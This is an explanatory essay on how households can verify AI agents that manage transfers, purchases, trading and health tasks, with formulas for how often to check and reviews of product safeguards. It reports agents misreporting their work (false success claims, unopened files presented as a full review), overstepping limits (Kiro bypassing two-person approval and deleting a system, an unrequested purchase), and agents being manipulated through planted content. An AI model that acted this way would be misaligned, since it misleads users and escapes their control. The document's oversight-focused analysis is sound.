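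False claims are also common in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents had given to programmers with the records of each session. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. Of the 339 claims in the study that agents took back after a user objected, 69% had overstated what the work achieved.

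A user who checked fairly carefully would still have believed some of those claims, because real evidence accompanied them. One agent reported that a corrected program was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it had tested the old version, which was still running.

Ruth's agent could make the same mistake with money. In an illustrative case, the May transfer fails, and the agent finds the bank's confirmation of the April transfer and attaches it to its report. The document is genuine and shows the right amount and account, so unless Ruth reads the date, checking it makes her more confident that the May transfer went through. In a simpler hypothetical case involving her health, the agent reports that it has reordered her blood-pressure tablets, but the pharmacy's form timed out on the last page, and she finds out when she goes to collect them.

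### Summaries that leave something out

A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by having them review collections of files with planted defects. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by that generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

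Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew there was something left to check.

Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to strain a reviewer because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, so the 67.9% rate does not apply to everyday chores. The models are also a few months old. But greater ability did not make their reports more accurate. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47% of its runs, more than any other model, yet it claimed a complete review in 74% of the remaining runs.

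An omission is harder to catch than a false claim because the user has no statement to check. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to review a month of overnight pulse readings. It opens 22 of the 30 nights and reports that her average was steady. That is true of those 22 nights, but her heart raced on three of the eight it skipped. Or suppose the agent's monthly summary shows $120 spent at the pharmacy, but leaves out that the shop charged her twice for one $60 purchase. Ruth could check every figure in that summary and find them all correct.

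Reading a fuller account of the agent's work may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used an agent that logged each of its steps. One of them read in the log that the agent had added three items to a takeaway order and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two. This looks like automation bias, since the interface also showed the browser.

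The researchers later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

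### Drift across many sessions

Some errors are too gradual for any single check to reveal. Wang and colleagues found 56 incidents in which an agent's behavior drifted from its role or from what the user wanted over repeated use. A Claude agent also drifted while running an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give things away. It set prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. Someone who checked early on might have seen only a single discount.

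A similar error in health monitoring could be much harder to notice. In an illustrative case, Ruth asks her agent to tell her if her resting pulse is higher than usual, and the agent defines "usual" as her average over the previous 30 days. Her pulse rises by one beat per minute every fortnight, from 66 in January to 92 in December. Because each day's reading is only about one beat above her recent average, the agent reports every morning that she is within her normal range. If she checks that day's reading on her watch, it will match the agent's. She would have to compare December with January to see the problem.

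Evidence for drift in agents that run by themselves is still limited, because only 13 of the 56 incidents involved an agent that was taking the lead. In the other 43, the user was involved throughout, as when a chatbot started using first names it had never been given.

### Authority that outgrows its purpose

Users often grant a permission for one job and never take it back. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which access or authority spread beyond its first purpose, and in 28 of them the agent was working largely on its own. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. It deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on, bypassing a rule that two people must approve such changes. As a result, an Amazon cloud service was offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

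An agent can also overstep within a single task. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He could see that charge, but overstepping may be harder to notice when an agent gradually extends its authority from one task to others. In a hypothetical case, Ruth saves her card so the agent can buy a blood-pressure cuff, and six months later the agent uses the card to renew the paid version of the cuff's app. She also lets the agent read her medical record to list her tablets, and it later mentions her blood pressure on a job application it fills in for her. The app charge is genuine and the form is accurate, so she will find nothing wrong if she looks only for mistakes.

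A user can accept that an agent did a job competently and still wish it had asked before acting. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this feeling delegation regret in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task. On average, they rated their wish to be asked first at 4.65 out of 5 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task.

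The students also rated the email the least successful of the five results, at 3.70 out of 5, so some of their unhappiness may have been with the email itself. The task was to send the email, and one student admitted telling OpenClaw to do so but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Some of the regret was therefore about permission that people had given before thinking about its limits.

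A smaller incident in the same study is more relevant to hidden errors. OpenClaw saved a schedule to a file the students had not asked for, and 8 of the 20 wrote that this surprised them. One complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the file. The schedule itself was useful, so a student who judged only the result would have had no reason to look further.

### Asking the agent whether all went well

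If Ruth is uneasy about a transfer, the easiest check is to ask the agent whether it went through. But the answer comes from the same source as the original report, so if the agent misread the bank's page or never recorded a failed step, it will probably say yes.

Suppose one transfer in 20 fails. If an agent says "yes" every time Ruth asks whether a transfer went through, the chance of failure stays at 5%. If her question makes the agent discover half of its failures, a "yes" lowers the chance to about 2.6%. Ruth can't tell which kind of agent she has, and a "yes" from either will probably reassure her. Outsiders can also plant false information in the content an agent reads, and the agent may repeat it in its answers.

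In their survey, Mittal and colleagues used a scenario of this kind that a language model had written from real posts. A programmer asks an agent whether the program uses a new safety check. The agent says yes and points to a specific line. That line is a comment, which the computer ignores, but the agent keeps insisting that the check is in use.

Asking does sometimes work. In all 339 claims that Yang and colleagues studied, a user objected and the agent backed down. In one session, the agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14 after it had added four. The user asked how the total could have jumped so far, and the agent counted the files again and found ten. The user had asked about a specific discrepancy, which sent the agent back to the files. A general question such as "Did everything go well?" doesn't identify a problem or send the agent back to check. Yang and colleagues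 left out cases in which the agent didn't back down, so their collection can't show how often a challenge succeeds.

A second AI can also miss false claims, even when it has all the evidence, though the technology is improving. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra full access to the records of each session and asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. A detector they built with the same model to look for patterns they had identified caught 87%. Advani's older AI judges did far worse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, mainly because confident closing messages swayed them.

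### Right the first three times

Ruth checked the agent's first three transfers, and all three were correct. How much she can infer about the fourth depends on the agent's consistency, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines as whether a system behaves the same way across repeated runs under identical conditions. Agents often behave differently from run to run, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) attributes to chance in the agent's decisions, ambiguity in the task and complicated interactions with the environment.

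Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeatedly gave agents identical requests. The agents were fairly consistent in choosing the same tools in the same order (0.87 out of 1), but less so in the details they entered (0.69). This variation in details had no significant effect on whether the agents succeeded, but it may matter more in a bank transfer, where the details are the amount and the account number.

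Even a small error rate adds up when a standing instruction runs many times. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that all *k* runs succeed is *p* to the power *k* (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026). An agent that gets 99% of transfers right has a 77% chance of getting through 26 fortnightly paydays without a mistake. Three early successes are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, since one with a 10% chance of getting each transfer wrong has a 73% chance of passing Ruth's first three checks.

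Better models seem to be more consistent. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents tried to diagnose faults in computer systems, with three attempts at each case. In about a third of the cases, a weaker model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. With a stronger model, that share fell to 7% or 8%.

But an agent can give consistent answers that are wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each analytical task. In one category, 11 of them had no task on which all three attempts were right, and the same failures tended to recur. Having the agent repeat such a task and comparing the answers would not reveal an error it made both times.

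## What should a user check, and how often?

Ruth could compare her bank balance with her agent's messages every night or once a year. Engineers faced the same choice with standby generators and stored missiles, which can break unnoticed until someone needs them. In *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, Kamins (1960) looked for the time between tests that gave the most readiness for the money. Ruth can use similar reasoning to get a rough rule for how often to check for errors that cost her more the longer they go unnoticed.

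### A rule for the interval

The rule is a simple model, and it leaves a good deal out. Let *c* be the cost of one check, which is mostly Ruth's time. Errors arrive at an average rate of *λ* per day (not the same *λ* as in the subscription model), and each one loses her *L* dollars a day until she finds it. If she checks every *T* days, the checks cost *c*/*T* a day. An error can start at any point between two checks, so on average it runs for half the interval and costs *LT*/2. Adding the two gives:

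cost per day = *c*/*T* + *λLT*/2

Checking less often shrinks the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at:

best *T* = √(2*c* / (*λL*))

Suppose a check takes Ruth 15 minutes, which she values at $5. Her agent makes two errors a year, and each costs her $10 a day until she finds it. Then *λ* is 2/365, and the best interval is √182.5, or about 13.5 days. Ruth gets paid every two weeks, so she could check on payday.

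| Interval | Checks, per year | Losses, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | $1,825 | $10 | $1,835 |
| Every week | $261 | $70 | $331 |
| Every 13.5 days | $135 | $135 | $270 |
| Every 30 days | $61 | $300 | $361 |
| Every 91 days | $20 | $910 | $930 |

The exact interval doesn't matter much. Ruth could double it or halve it and pay only a quarter more. *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?* (Baker, 1990) gives a similar example of a machine that earns $1,000 a day and breaks down about once in 100 days. An inspection costs $100 and a repair $5,000. The best interval is 4.66 days, which leaves an average profit of $906 a day. Inspecting every ten days leaves $894, and inspecting daily leaves $845.

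Because of the square root, a more accurate agent reduces the need for checking less than people might expect. If the agent makes a quarter as many errors, Ruth should check half as often, about once a month. At the best interval, her total cost is √(2*cλL*) a day, so halving the cost of a check saves her as much as halving the number of errors. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes a related argument about regulated firms, where the cost of checking may limit the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Ruth can't make her agent more accurate, but she can cut each check to five minutes by keeping a list of her regular bills next to the banking app.

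### Checks that miss things

The calculation so far assumes that every check finds every error. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, worked out what to do when a check can miss one. If each of Ruth's checks has only a 50% chance of catching an error, the error goes unnoticed, on average, for half an interval before her first check and one full interval after it. The average delay rises from 0.5*T* to 1.5*T*, the best interval falls to about 7.8 days, and her yearly cost rises from $270 to $468.

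A complete check would be worth doing even if it took nearly three times as long. At $15 per check, she would do it every 23 days and pay the same $468. So if she can do a complete check for less than $15, she should do one every few weeks rather than a careless one every week.

This calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the error, but some checks miss the same error every time. Reading an agent's log more often may not help if the error isn't in the log, or if it is hard to see there, as it was for participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

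### What the rule takes for granted

The model also assumes that errors come at a steady rate, losses grow at a steady pace, and Ruth fixes a problem as soon as she finds it. The square-root formula is an approximation that works well when errors are rare. It gives 4.47 days instead of 4.66 for Baker's machine, and it is off by only a few hours for Ruth.

A steady error rate is less realistic, because an agent is presumably more likely to go wrong just after an update or when Ruth's employer changes the pay date. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on maintenance, gives a version of the formula for error rates that change, in which checks per month rise with the square root of the current rate. If an update made errors nine times as likely for a while, Ruth should check three times as often, or every four to five days.

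The harder problem is that she doesn't know the error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard statistical rule to estimate an upper limit. After a run of checks with no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about three divided by the number of checks. A year of 26 correct transfers therefore only rules out error rates above about 11%.

Lijo applies the rule to someone who checks documents that an AI has drafted. Finding an error takes five minutes on average, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and the person would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be confident of that. Ruth's stakes are lower, so she wouldn't need the same number, but at one transfer a fortnight, 352 checks would take her more than 13 years.

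For one-off jobs like these, being too suspicious is also safer than being too trusting. In the same example, someone who believes a fairly error-prone AI is ten times as reliable as it is loses about 34 minutes per task, counting the effect of missed errors. Someone who makes the opposite mistake wastes about 7 minutes on extra checking. These figures come from a model of an ideal worker, and Lijo's only experiment on that model used an AI reviewer, not people.

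### When the check comes too late

The formula applies only to losses that grow until someone checks. An insulin overdose does its harm within hours, and an irreversible transfer may lose the money immediately. If each error causes a fixed loss *D* at once, the daily cost becomes *c*/*T* + *λD*. Checking more often doesn't reduce *λD*, so under the formula the daily cost would be lowest if Ruth never checked.

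If a faulty sensor causes an overdose, it may cause another, which a later check can still prevent. But no review schedule can prevent the first overdose. That requires a safeguard that acts beforehand, such as an approval step, a cap or an automatic stop.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model of when an agent should pause mid-task and ask the user to confirm its work so far, then tested it with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent. The pauses cut the average time per task by 13.5% compared with a single confirmation at the end. The saving was about 29% when the agent went wrong early, but tasks took slightly longer with the pauses when it went wrong late.

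Zhou and colleagues' model accounts only for time, so it suits filling a shopping basket better than making a bank transfer. They point out that some errors lose money or do permanent damage, and suggest studying compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Ruth would need to limit the number of checkpoints to avoid approval fatigue.

Other losses can be reversed only until a deadline. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days, Ruth has that long to get a full refund for a cuff that doesn't fit. A fortnightly check would leave her at least two weeks to send it back, but a quarterly one would usually come too late.

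### Using an independent record

Ruth can judge whether a record is independent by asking whether it would still be right if the agent were wrong. Her bank's own app is independent, but a bank document that the agent attaches to its message isn't, because the agent chose it. A fingerstick test is an independent check on blood sugar, but an insulin pump's history isn't. For a repeat prescription, she can look in the pharmacy bag.

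An agent's log of its own actions is less reliable than it looks. When Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use real agents, the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. In one travel booking, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

Agents can also report problems that don't exist. *LiveMACE* (2026) tested trading agents that had to follow written rules, including one that no cryptocurrency could make up more than 15% of the portfolio. One agent reported that two of its holdings had exceeded the limit and began correcting them, but a mechanical check of the account found no breach. In another round, an agent kept to the rules but left no sign that it had checked them. The second agent was the greater concern, but someone who read only the reports would have worried about the first.

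Ruth also can't rely on the agent to check its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their finished work more than 99% of the time, but many errors remained. Even when a check correctly found an error, the agents fixed it only about half the time.

Ruth should check each claim in the agent's report against her bank statement, which will catch a transfer that never happened. She should also look for each line of the statement in the report, to catch any payment the agent didn't mention. It also helps to work out the right answer before reading the agent's. If her balance was $940 on payday and her instruction is to keep $800, she should expect to find $140 in savings.

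### Why investment returns say little

Suppose Ruth's husband, Sam, lets an agent trade shares with $3,000 in a separate account. Checking whether the account has beaten the market would take far too long to show him whether the agent is any good.

Say the agent falls short of an index fund by an average of 5 percentage points a year, or about $150. The gap won't be 5 points every year, because the agent holds different shares from the index. Investors call the typical size of this yearly variation tracking error, and 10% is a plausible figure for an account with a few dozen shares or fewer. After *n* years, the uncertainty in the average gap (its standard error) is 10/√*n*. By the usual convention, Sam can rule out bad luck once the gap is at least two standard errors:

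5 = 2 × 10/√*n*, so *n* = (2 × 10/5)² = 16 years

After 16 years, he would still have only a 50% chance of detecting a gap that large, since the measured average could fall on either side of the true one. For an 80% chance, he would need about 32 years. If the shortfall were 2 points a year, the same formula would give 100 years. Some statistical methods raise an alarm sooner by tracking the running total, but they also produce false alarms. Sam's agent will probably run on a different model by next year anyway.

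Tests of trading agents show the same problem. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six language models through three periods of the American stock market, for a total of 91 runs. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in their random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

Wang also calculated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the market and common investment styles explain. One year's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 points, so an agent would need to beat or trail its benchmark by roughly 14 points for the result to be distinguishable from luck, and none of the 91 runs did. On average, the agents' trades were no better than buying or selling a random share from the same industry on the same day.

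A good year can therefore be mistaken for skill. In 2022, all six models lost less on average than a fund tracking the S&P 500 index, which lost 18.6%, because they had kept more than half their money out of shares. Wang tested small and mid-sized models, but *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) similarly found that the returns of ten leading models trading Chinese shares came largely from market and style exposure.

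### Checking conduct

Sam can learn much more from what the agent did. His broker's statement lists every trade and fee, and a month is enough to see whether the agent is following his instructions. He should look at five things:

- the fees and other trading costs
- the number of trades
- the share of the account in its largest holding
- the share in cash
- any trade that his written instructions don't allow

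Costs show why this is faster. Wang's test charges at least 0.05% per trade, which sounds trivial. But an agent that sells everything and buys new shares each week pays that twice a week, or about 5.2% of the account over a year. That is as large as the shortfall that would take 16 years to show up reliably in Sam's returns, and he could spot it by counting one month's trades. (He does need to count them, because some of the cost comes from the price the agent gets and won't appear on the statement as a fee.)

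Wang's results on rules also show that a change in an agent's behavior can be easier to detect than a change in its returns. An instruction to hold at least 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky lowered one model's share in stocks by about 30 percentage points on average, and the share fell in all six comparisons. Those comparisons could not show whether the instruction raised or lowered returns, because its effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

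An agent can follow its rules and still lose money. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied 2,627 trades, most of them simulated, by four agents that their own company runs. All four largely kept to their limits, but one lost money on average. Naja and colleagues have a product to sell, but they disclose that between 13 and 25 August 2026 a configuration setting switched off the software that closed losing trades. A customer who trusted the stated rules would have believed that protection was still working, but could have discovered the failure in the trade records once a price fell past the point where the software should have sold.

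Sam can't use a conduct check to decide whether to have a trading agent at all. He needs outside evidence for that, and so far it favors an index fund for anyone without a strategy they already have reason to trust.

### The case for looking less

Some economists have argued that investors should look at their accounts less often. One reason is myopic loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size and to judge investments over short periods. A fund that returns 7% a year on average, with yearly ups and downs of about 16%, will lose money on roughly 49% of days but in only a third of years and 8% of decades, so someone who looks every day sees far more losses than someone who looks once a year.

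*An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods* (Gneezy and Potters, 1997) found that people took less risk when they evaluated their returns more often. *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (Thaler, Tversky and colleagues, 1997) found in a similar experiment that the investors with the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money.

Researchers disagree about how well this applies outside the laboratory. *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk Taking* describes recent evidence that the effect appears only in highly artificial settings, and retests the effect with far more statistical power than nearly all earlier studies had. Also, taking less risk is a mistake only if the risk was worth taking, and it may not be when a household needs the money for next month's rent.

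The other argument doesn't depend on emotion. *Optimal Inattention to the Stock Market* (Panageas, Abel and Eberly, 2007) models an investor who pays a cost each time they look at their portfolio and lives off a separate cash account in between. The investor's best plan is to look at regular intervals.

*Optimal Inattention to the Stock Market With Information Costs and Transactions Costs* (Abel, Eberly and Panageas, 2009) adds a cost for moving money. In its model, investors eventually settle into checking at a fixed interval, rather than in response to price changes, unless the fixed cost of a transfer is large. The optimal interval can be long even when checking costs very little.

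This advice is compatible with a fortnightly check of the agent because the two have different purposes. Abel and colleagues study when an investor should look at a portfolio's value and move money. Their investor has no agent that might misread a balance or ignore an instruction. The inspection rule is about how soon to find such errors. Sam can therefore inspect the agent every month and still leave his investments alone. He stops the agent if it has broken its instructions, even if the account is up, and otherwise changes nothing, even if the account is down 10%.

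In practice the two are hard to separate, because a broker's app is likely to show the day's gain or loss first. Sam could read the monthly statement instead and go straight to the list of trades. He could also decide in advance to reconsider the strategy only once a year, on a fixed date.

Like people, trading agents can react to a falling market by selling. In Wang's replay of the 2020 crash, the agents held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and only 14% at its lowest point. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they held 42%. A user who set a rule for how much cash to hold, and checked each month that the agent was following it, would notice that kind of selling.

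### One household's routine

Ruth and Sam write down what each agent may do, since they can't check its actions against an instruction they only half remember. Ruth's agent keeps $800 in the current account and moves the rest to savings. It may buy only what she approves. Sam's agent must hold at least 30% of the account in cash, put no more than 15% in any one company, and make no more than eight trades a month.

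| What they compare | Independent record | When | What stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount moved to savings, and the money left for rent | Both balances in the bank's own app | Payday evening, before the rent is due | A wrong, missing or repeated transfer |
| Purchases and renewals | Each line of the card statement | Every second payday | A charge that Ruth did not approve |
| Trades, costs, largest holding and cash | The broker's trade confirmations and statement | Monthly | A trade outside the written rules, or costs above $5 a month |
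| Reordered tablets | The pharmacy's own confirmation, then the box | When two weeks' supply is left | An order that the pharmacy doesn't have |
| Blood pressure | Cuff readings that Ruth writes down | As often as her doctor advises | A high reading goes to the doctor, whatever the agent reports |
| Resting pulse now and six months ago | The watch's own chart, and a pulse counted by hand | Twice a year | A clear rise that the agent never mentioned |

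The payday check takes about five minutes, and the monthly checks take about twenty in total. Including two longer sessions a year to look for slow changes and forgotten subscriptions, the routine takes less than eight hours a year, not counting the blood-pressure readings. Some checks are less frequent than they could be, partly because extra health checks cause more false alarms.

Ruth checks her savings before the rent is due because a bad transfer could immediately trigger an overdraft fee. Sam is more likely to have small losses that build up over time. If he expects one error a year that costs $2 a day, and each check costs him $5, the formula gives 43 days between checks, so a monthly statement is close enough. His $5 limit on costs is 2% of the account a year. Both also check after an update to the agent, a new permission, or a change in pay or rent.

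If a check fails, Ruth cuts off the agent's access in her bank's settings rather than asking the agent to stop, because it has just malfunctioned. She then goes through her statement back to the last clean check. She writes down the date of each check so that she knows how far back to go. She also stops the agent if the money is right but its report is wrong, because she relies on those reports between checks. Before she restores the standing instruction, she approves each transfer herself for the next three paydays and compares each result with her bank balance.

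## Which product safeguards limit the harm, and what do they cost?

Ruth and Sam's routine only helps if they keep it up, and it can't prevent a loss that happens all at once. Companies can build in safeguards that act sooner or keep working when nobody is checking. Every safeguard has drawbacks and misses some failures.

### Limits on money and trades

Robinhood keeps an agent's money in a separate account. Sam's agent can trade with the $3,000 he put there but can't use the rest of his savings. Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time, Roberts reports. For shopping, Robinhood (2026) offers a virtual card with a spending limit that only the customer controls.

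The separate account and the card limit hold even if the agent misunderstands its instructions, because Robinhood enforces them. If Sam only tells his agent to stay under $200 a day, the limit works only as long as the agent follows it. Enforced limits are most useful against a single large error. Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all 52 million tokens instead of the intended $300 or so worth, and a $500 limit on transfers would probably have prevented that.

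A daily cap also limits a small repeated leak, but the total depends on how often someone reviews the account. If the agent can lose at most *C* dollars a day and the user reviews its work every *T* days:

largest loss between reviews = *C* × *T*

With a cap of $200 a day and a fortnightly review, Sam can lose at most $200 × 14 = $2,800 between reviews. If the agent spent $200 a day on shares and they all fell by 10%, he would lose $280. Unlike the inspection formula, this calculation doesn't require him to guess how often the agent makes mistakes. Halving the cap lowers that limit as much as checking twice as often, and he only has to do it once.

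The bound fails if Sam skips a review, since 28 days at $200 is $5,600. A permission that expires after 14 days would fix this, because the agent would have to stop until he renewed it. The bound also fails if the $200 cap applies to each trade instead of each day, because the agent could make 20 trades in a day. A $15 subscription fits under the cap but can commit Ruth to a year of payments, and no spending cap limits the late fee on a bill the agent failed to pay.

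Leveraged positions, in which an investor controls assets worth more than the money they put in, can lose more than the account holds. Suppose the agent puts up $200 to control $2,000 worth of a cryptocurrency. A 10% fall wipes out the $200, and a 15% fall loses $300 unless the broker closes the position in time. According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, agents could at first only buy shares and sell the ones they had bought, so they couldn't lose more than the account held. But the company said in May that it would add options, cryptocurrency and futures. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the page that now advertises its agents, warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. Sam should keep his agent to shares it pays for in full.

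Limits also block legitimate actions. To avoid this, a cap has to be at least as large as the largest payment the agent should make, so an agent that pays a $900 rent bill can also make a $900 mistake. The separate account limits only trading. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can still read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

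### Approving each trade

Robinhood requires customers to approve each trade by default, but they have to opt in to approving purchases on the virtual card. Approving trades could help customers catch an order for $2,000 of shares instead of $200, but it won't help much with a bad trade that looks reasonable.

Approvals interrupt the user for every trade, and frequent interruptions lead to approval fatigue, as they seem to have done among Anthropic's testers. Approvals also don't suit a strategy that runs overnight, since the agent would have to wait for Sam to wake up. The customers most attracted to Robinhood's planned Loops will therefore have the strongest reason to turn approvals off, and will then depend on their limits.

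### Signed payment mandates

A cap controls how much an agent spends but not what it buys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an attempt to control both. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026 and added payments that an agent makes while the user is away, as described in Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. (The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that develops open standards for signing in and, now, for payments by agents.)

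AP2 uses mandates, which are digital records of what the user has authorized. Each has a cryptographic signature, so any later change to the record is detectable. A checkout mandate covers the goods and the shop, and a payment mandate covers the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the rules for both. Suppose Ruth wants her agent to buy a blood-pressure cuff when the price drops:

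1. The agent tells Ruth what it thinks she wants and drafts both mandates. They allow it to buy one of two named cuffs, from either of two named shops, for up to $60 on her usual card.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows her these terms. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They include the agent's digital key, so that no other agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
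3. Ruth goes to work. One of the cuffs drops to $55, so the agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the items and the price.
4. The agent signs a second pair of mandates for this purchase alone. They contain a hash, a short code calculated from the shop's record. If anyone changes the basket, the code no longer matches.
5. Ruth's bank or digital wallet checks the payment against the limits she signed, and then releases a payment token.
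6. The shop checks that the basket contains only what she allowed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket. Both send back signed receipts.

The shop should refuse the order if the agent adds a second cuff, and the bank should refuse the payment if the agent tries to spend $600. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can also ask Ruth to confirm the purchase herself. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts provide evidence of what she approved. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists what such evidence has to show, including what the user authorized and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

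None of this shows that the purchase was a good one. Suppose both cuffs on the list are too small for Ruth's arm. The shop can verify the model number and the bank can verify the price, but neither knows her arm size. Every signature would be valid, but she would still have to return the cuff. The agent drafted the terms, so if it misunderstood her, she may have signed terms that don't match what she wanted. According to AP2's security notes, an agent may "make poor purchase decisions", and the signed limits are meant to contain the damage.

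Outsiders can exploit the same gap. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) identifies 11 places in version 0.2 where an attacker might interfere. Signatures protect a transaction only after it is signed, so an attacker who manipulates what the agent reads beforehand can obtain a valid mandate for something the user never wanted.

The protocol's protections are also incomplete. A total budget works only if somebody keeps track of earlier payments. To avoid buying twice on one approval, the agent's software must wait until the shop or bank has rejected one purchase before it tries another. Banks may reject a second attempt, but AP2 doesn't require them to. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50, which looks like dollars. A company that confused the two could set a customer's limit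 100 times too high.

The more immediate problem is that most payments don't carry this information. In October 2026, shops, card issuers and card networks did not routinely exchange details of what a customer had authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework that would help them share these details.

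The main drawback of a mandate for users is that they have to decide the terms in advance. Narrower terms leave less to the agent but require users to sign more often. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. That person has approved a budget but not, say, a nonrefundable hotel. The standard it describes would record the terms an agent accepts and halt riskier choices until a person approves them.

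### Automatic stops and fallback modes

Insulin pumps have the best-tested automatic stops, because wearers can't monitor them while asleep. In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) studied 247 people with type 1 diabetes for three months. Half had a pump that stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell to a set level and the wearer didn't respond. This group had about 32% fewer episodes of low blood sugar at night than the others, with no meaningful difference in average blood sugar. This is strong evidence for a safeguard that works without any action from the user, although the pump followed a simple rule and was not an AI agent.

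A pump also needs a safe fallback for when it stops getting sensor readings. It can't keep adjusting doses without them, but stopping insulin for hours would be dangerous. The Omnipod 5, an automated pump made by Insulet, switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without readings. It then delivers insulin at its recent automatic rate or the background rate set for the wearer, whichever is lower.

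An automatic stop can be wrong, as it was for the boy in Altnickel's report and for users of the Tandem Mobi pumps that falsely detected blockages. It also misses false high readings, because it relies on the same sensor as the dosing.

With money, stopping is usually safer, but it depends on the task. If Sam's agent stops trading, he may miss a gain, but Ruth could owe a late fee if her agent stops paying the rent. She would do better to pay the rent by automatic payment from her bank and let the agent handle only her savings. Then the rent will still go out even if the agent fails completely, as long as the account has enough money.

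Stops also need testing, because a wrong setting can switch them off unnoticed, as happened to the trading agents that Naja and colleagues studied. A button is a weaker safeguard than an automatic stop, because Sam can't tap it if he doesn't know that anything is wrong. Robinhood lets customers disconnect an agent with one tap, but it also warns that AI-driven trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

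### Alerts that bypass the agent

Robinhood sends a notification whenever an agent makes a trade. This is more useful than a message from the agent, because it comes from the broker and will arrive even if the agent has no accurate record of what it did. Most banks offer similar alerts, such as a text when a balance falls below a chosen amount. These alerts are good at revealing unexpected transactions, including repeated ones.

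The best evidence comes from experiments at large British banks, reported in *Sending Out an SMS* (Grubb, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). The banks automatically enrolled customers in text alerts that warned them when they were about to incur overdraft charges. Charges for unarranged overdrafts and unpaid items fell by 17% to 19%, and charges for arranged overdrafts fell by 4% to 8%. Because enrolment was automatic, the alerts also reached people who would never have signed up.

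Still, more than four-fifths of the unarranged overdraft charges remained. Before the experiments, customers could have avoided over half of their overdrafts by using savings or cheaper credit they already had. The alerts achieved less than half of that possible saving. Many people don't act on a warning even when it is correct, timely and about their own money.

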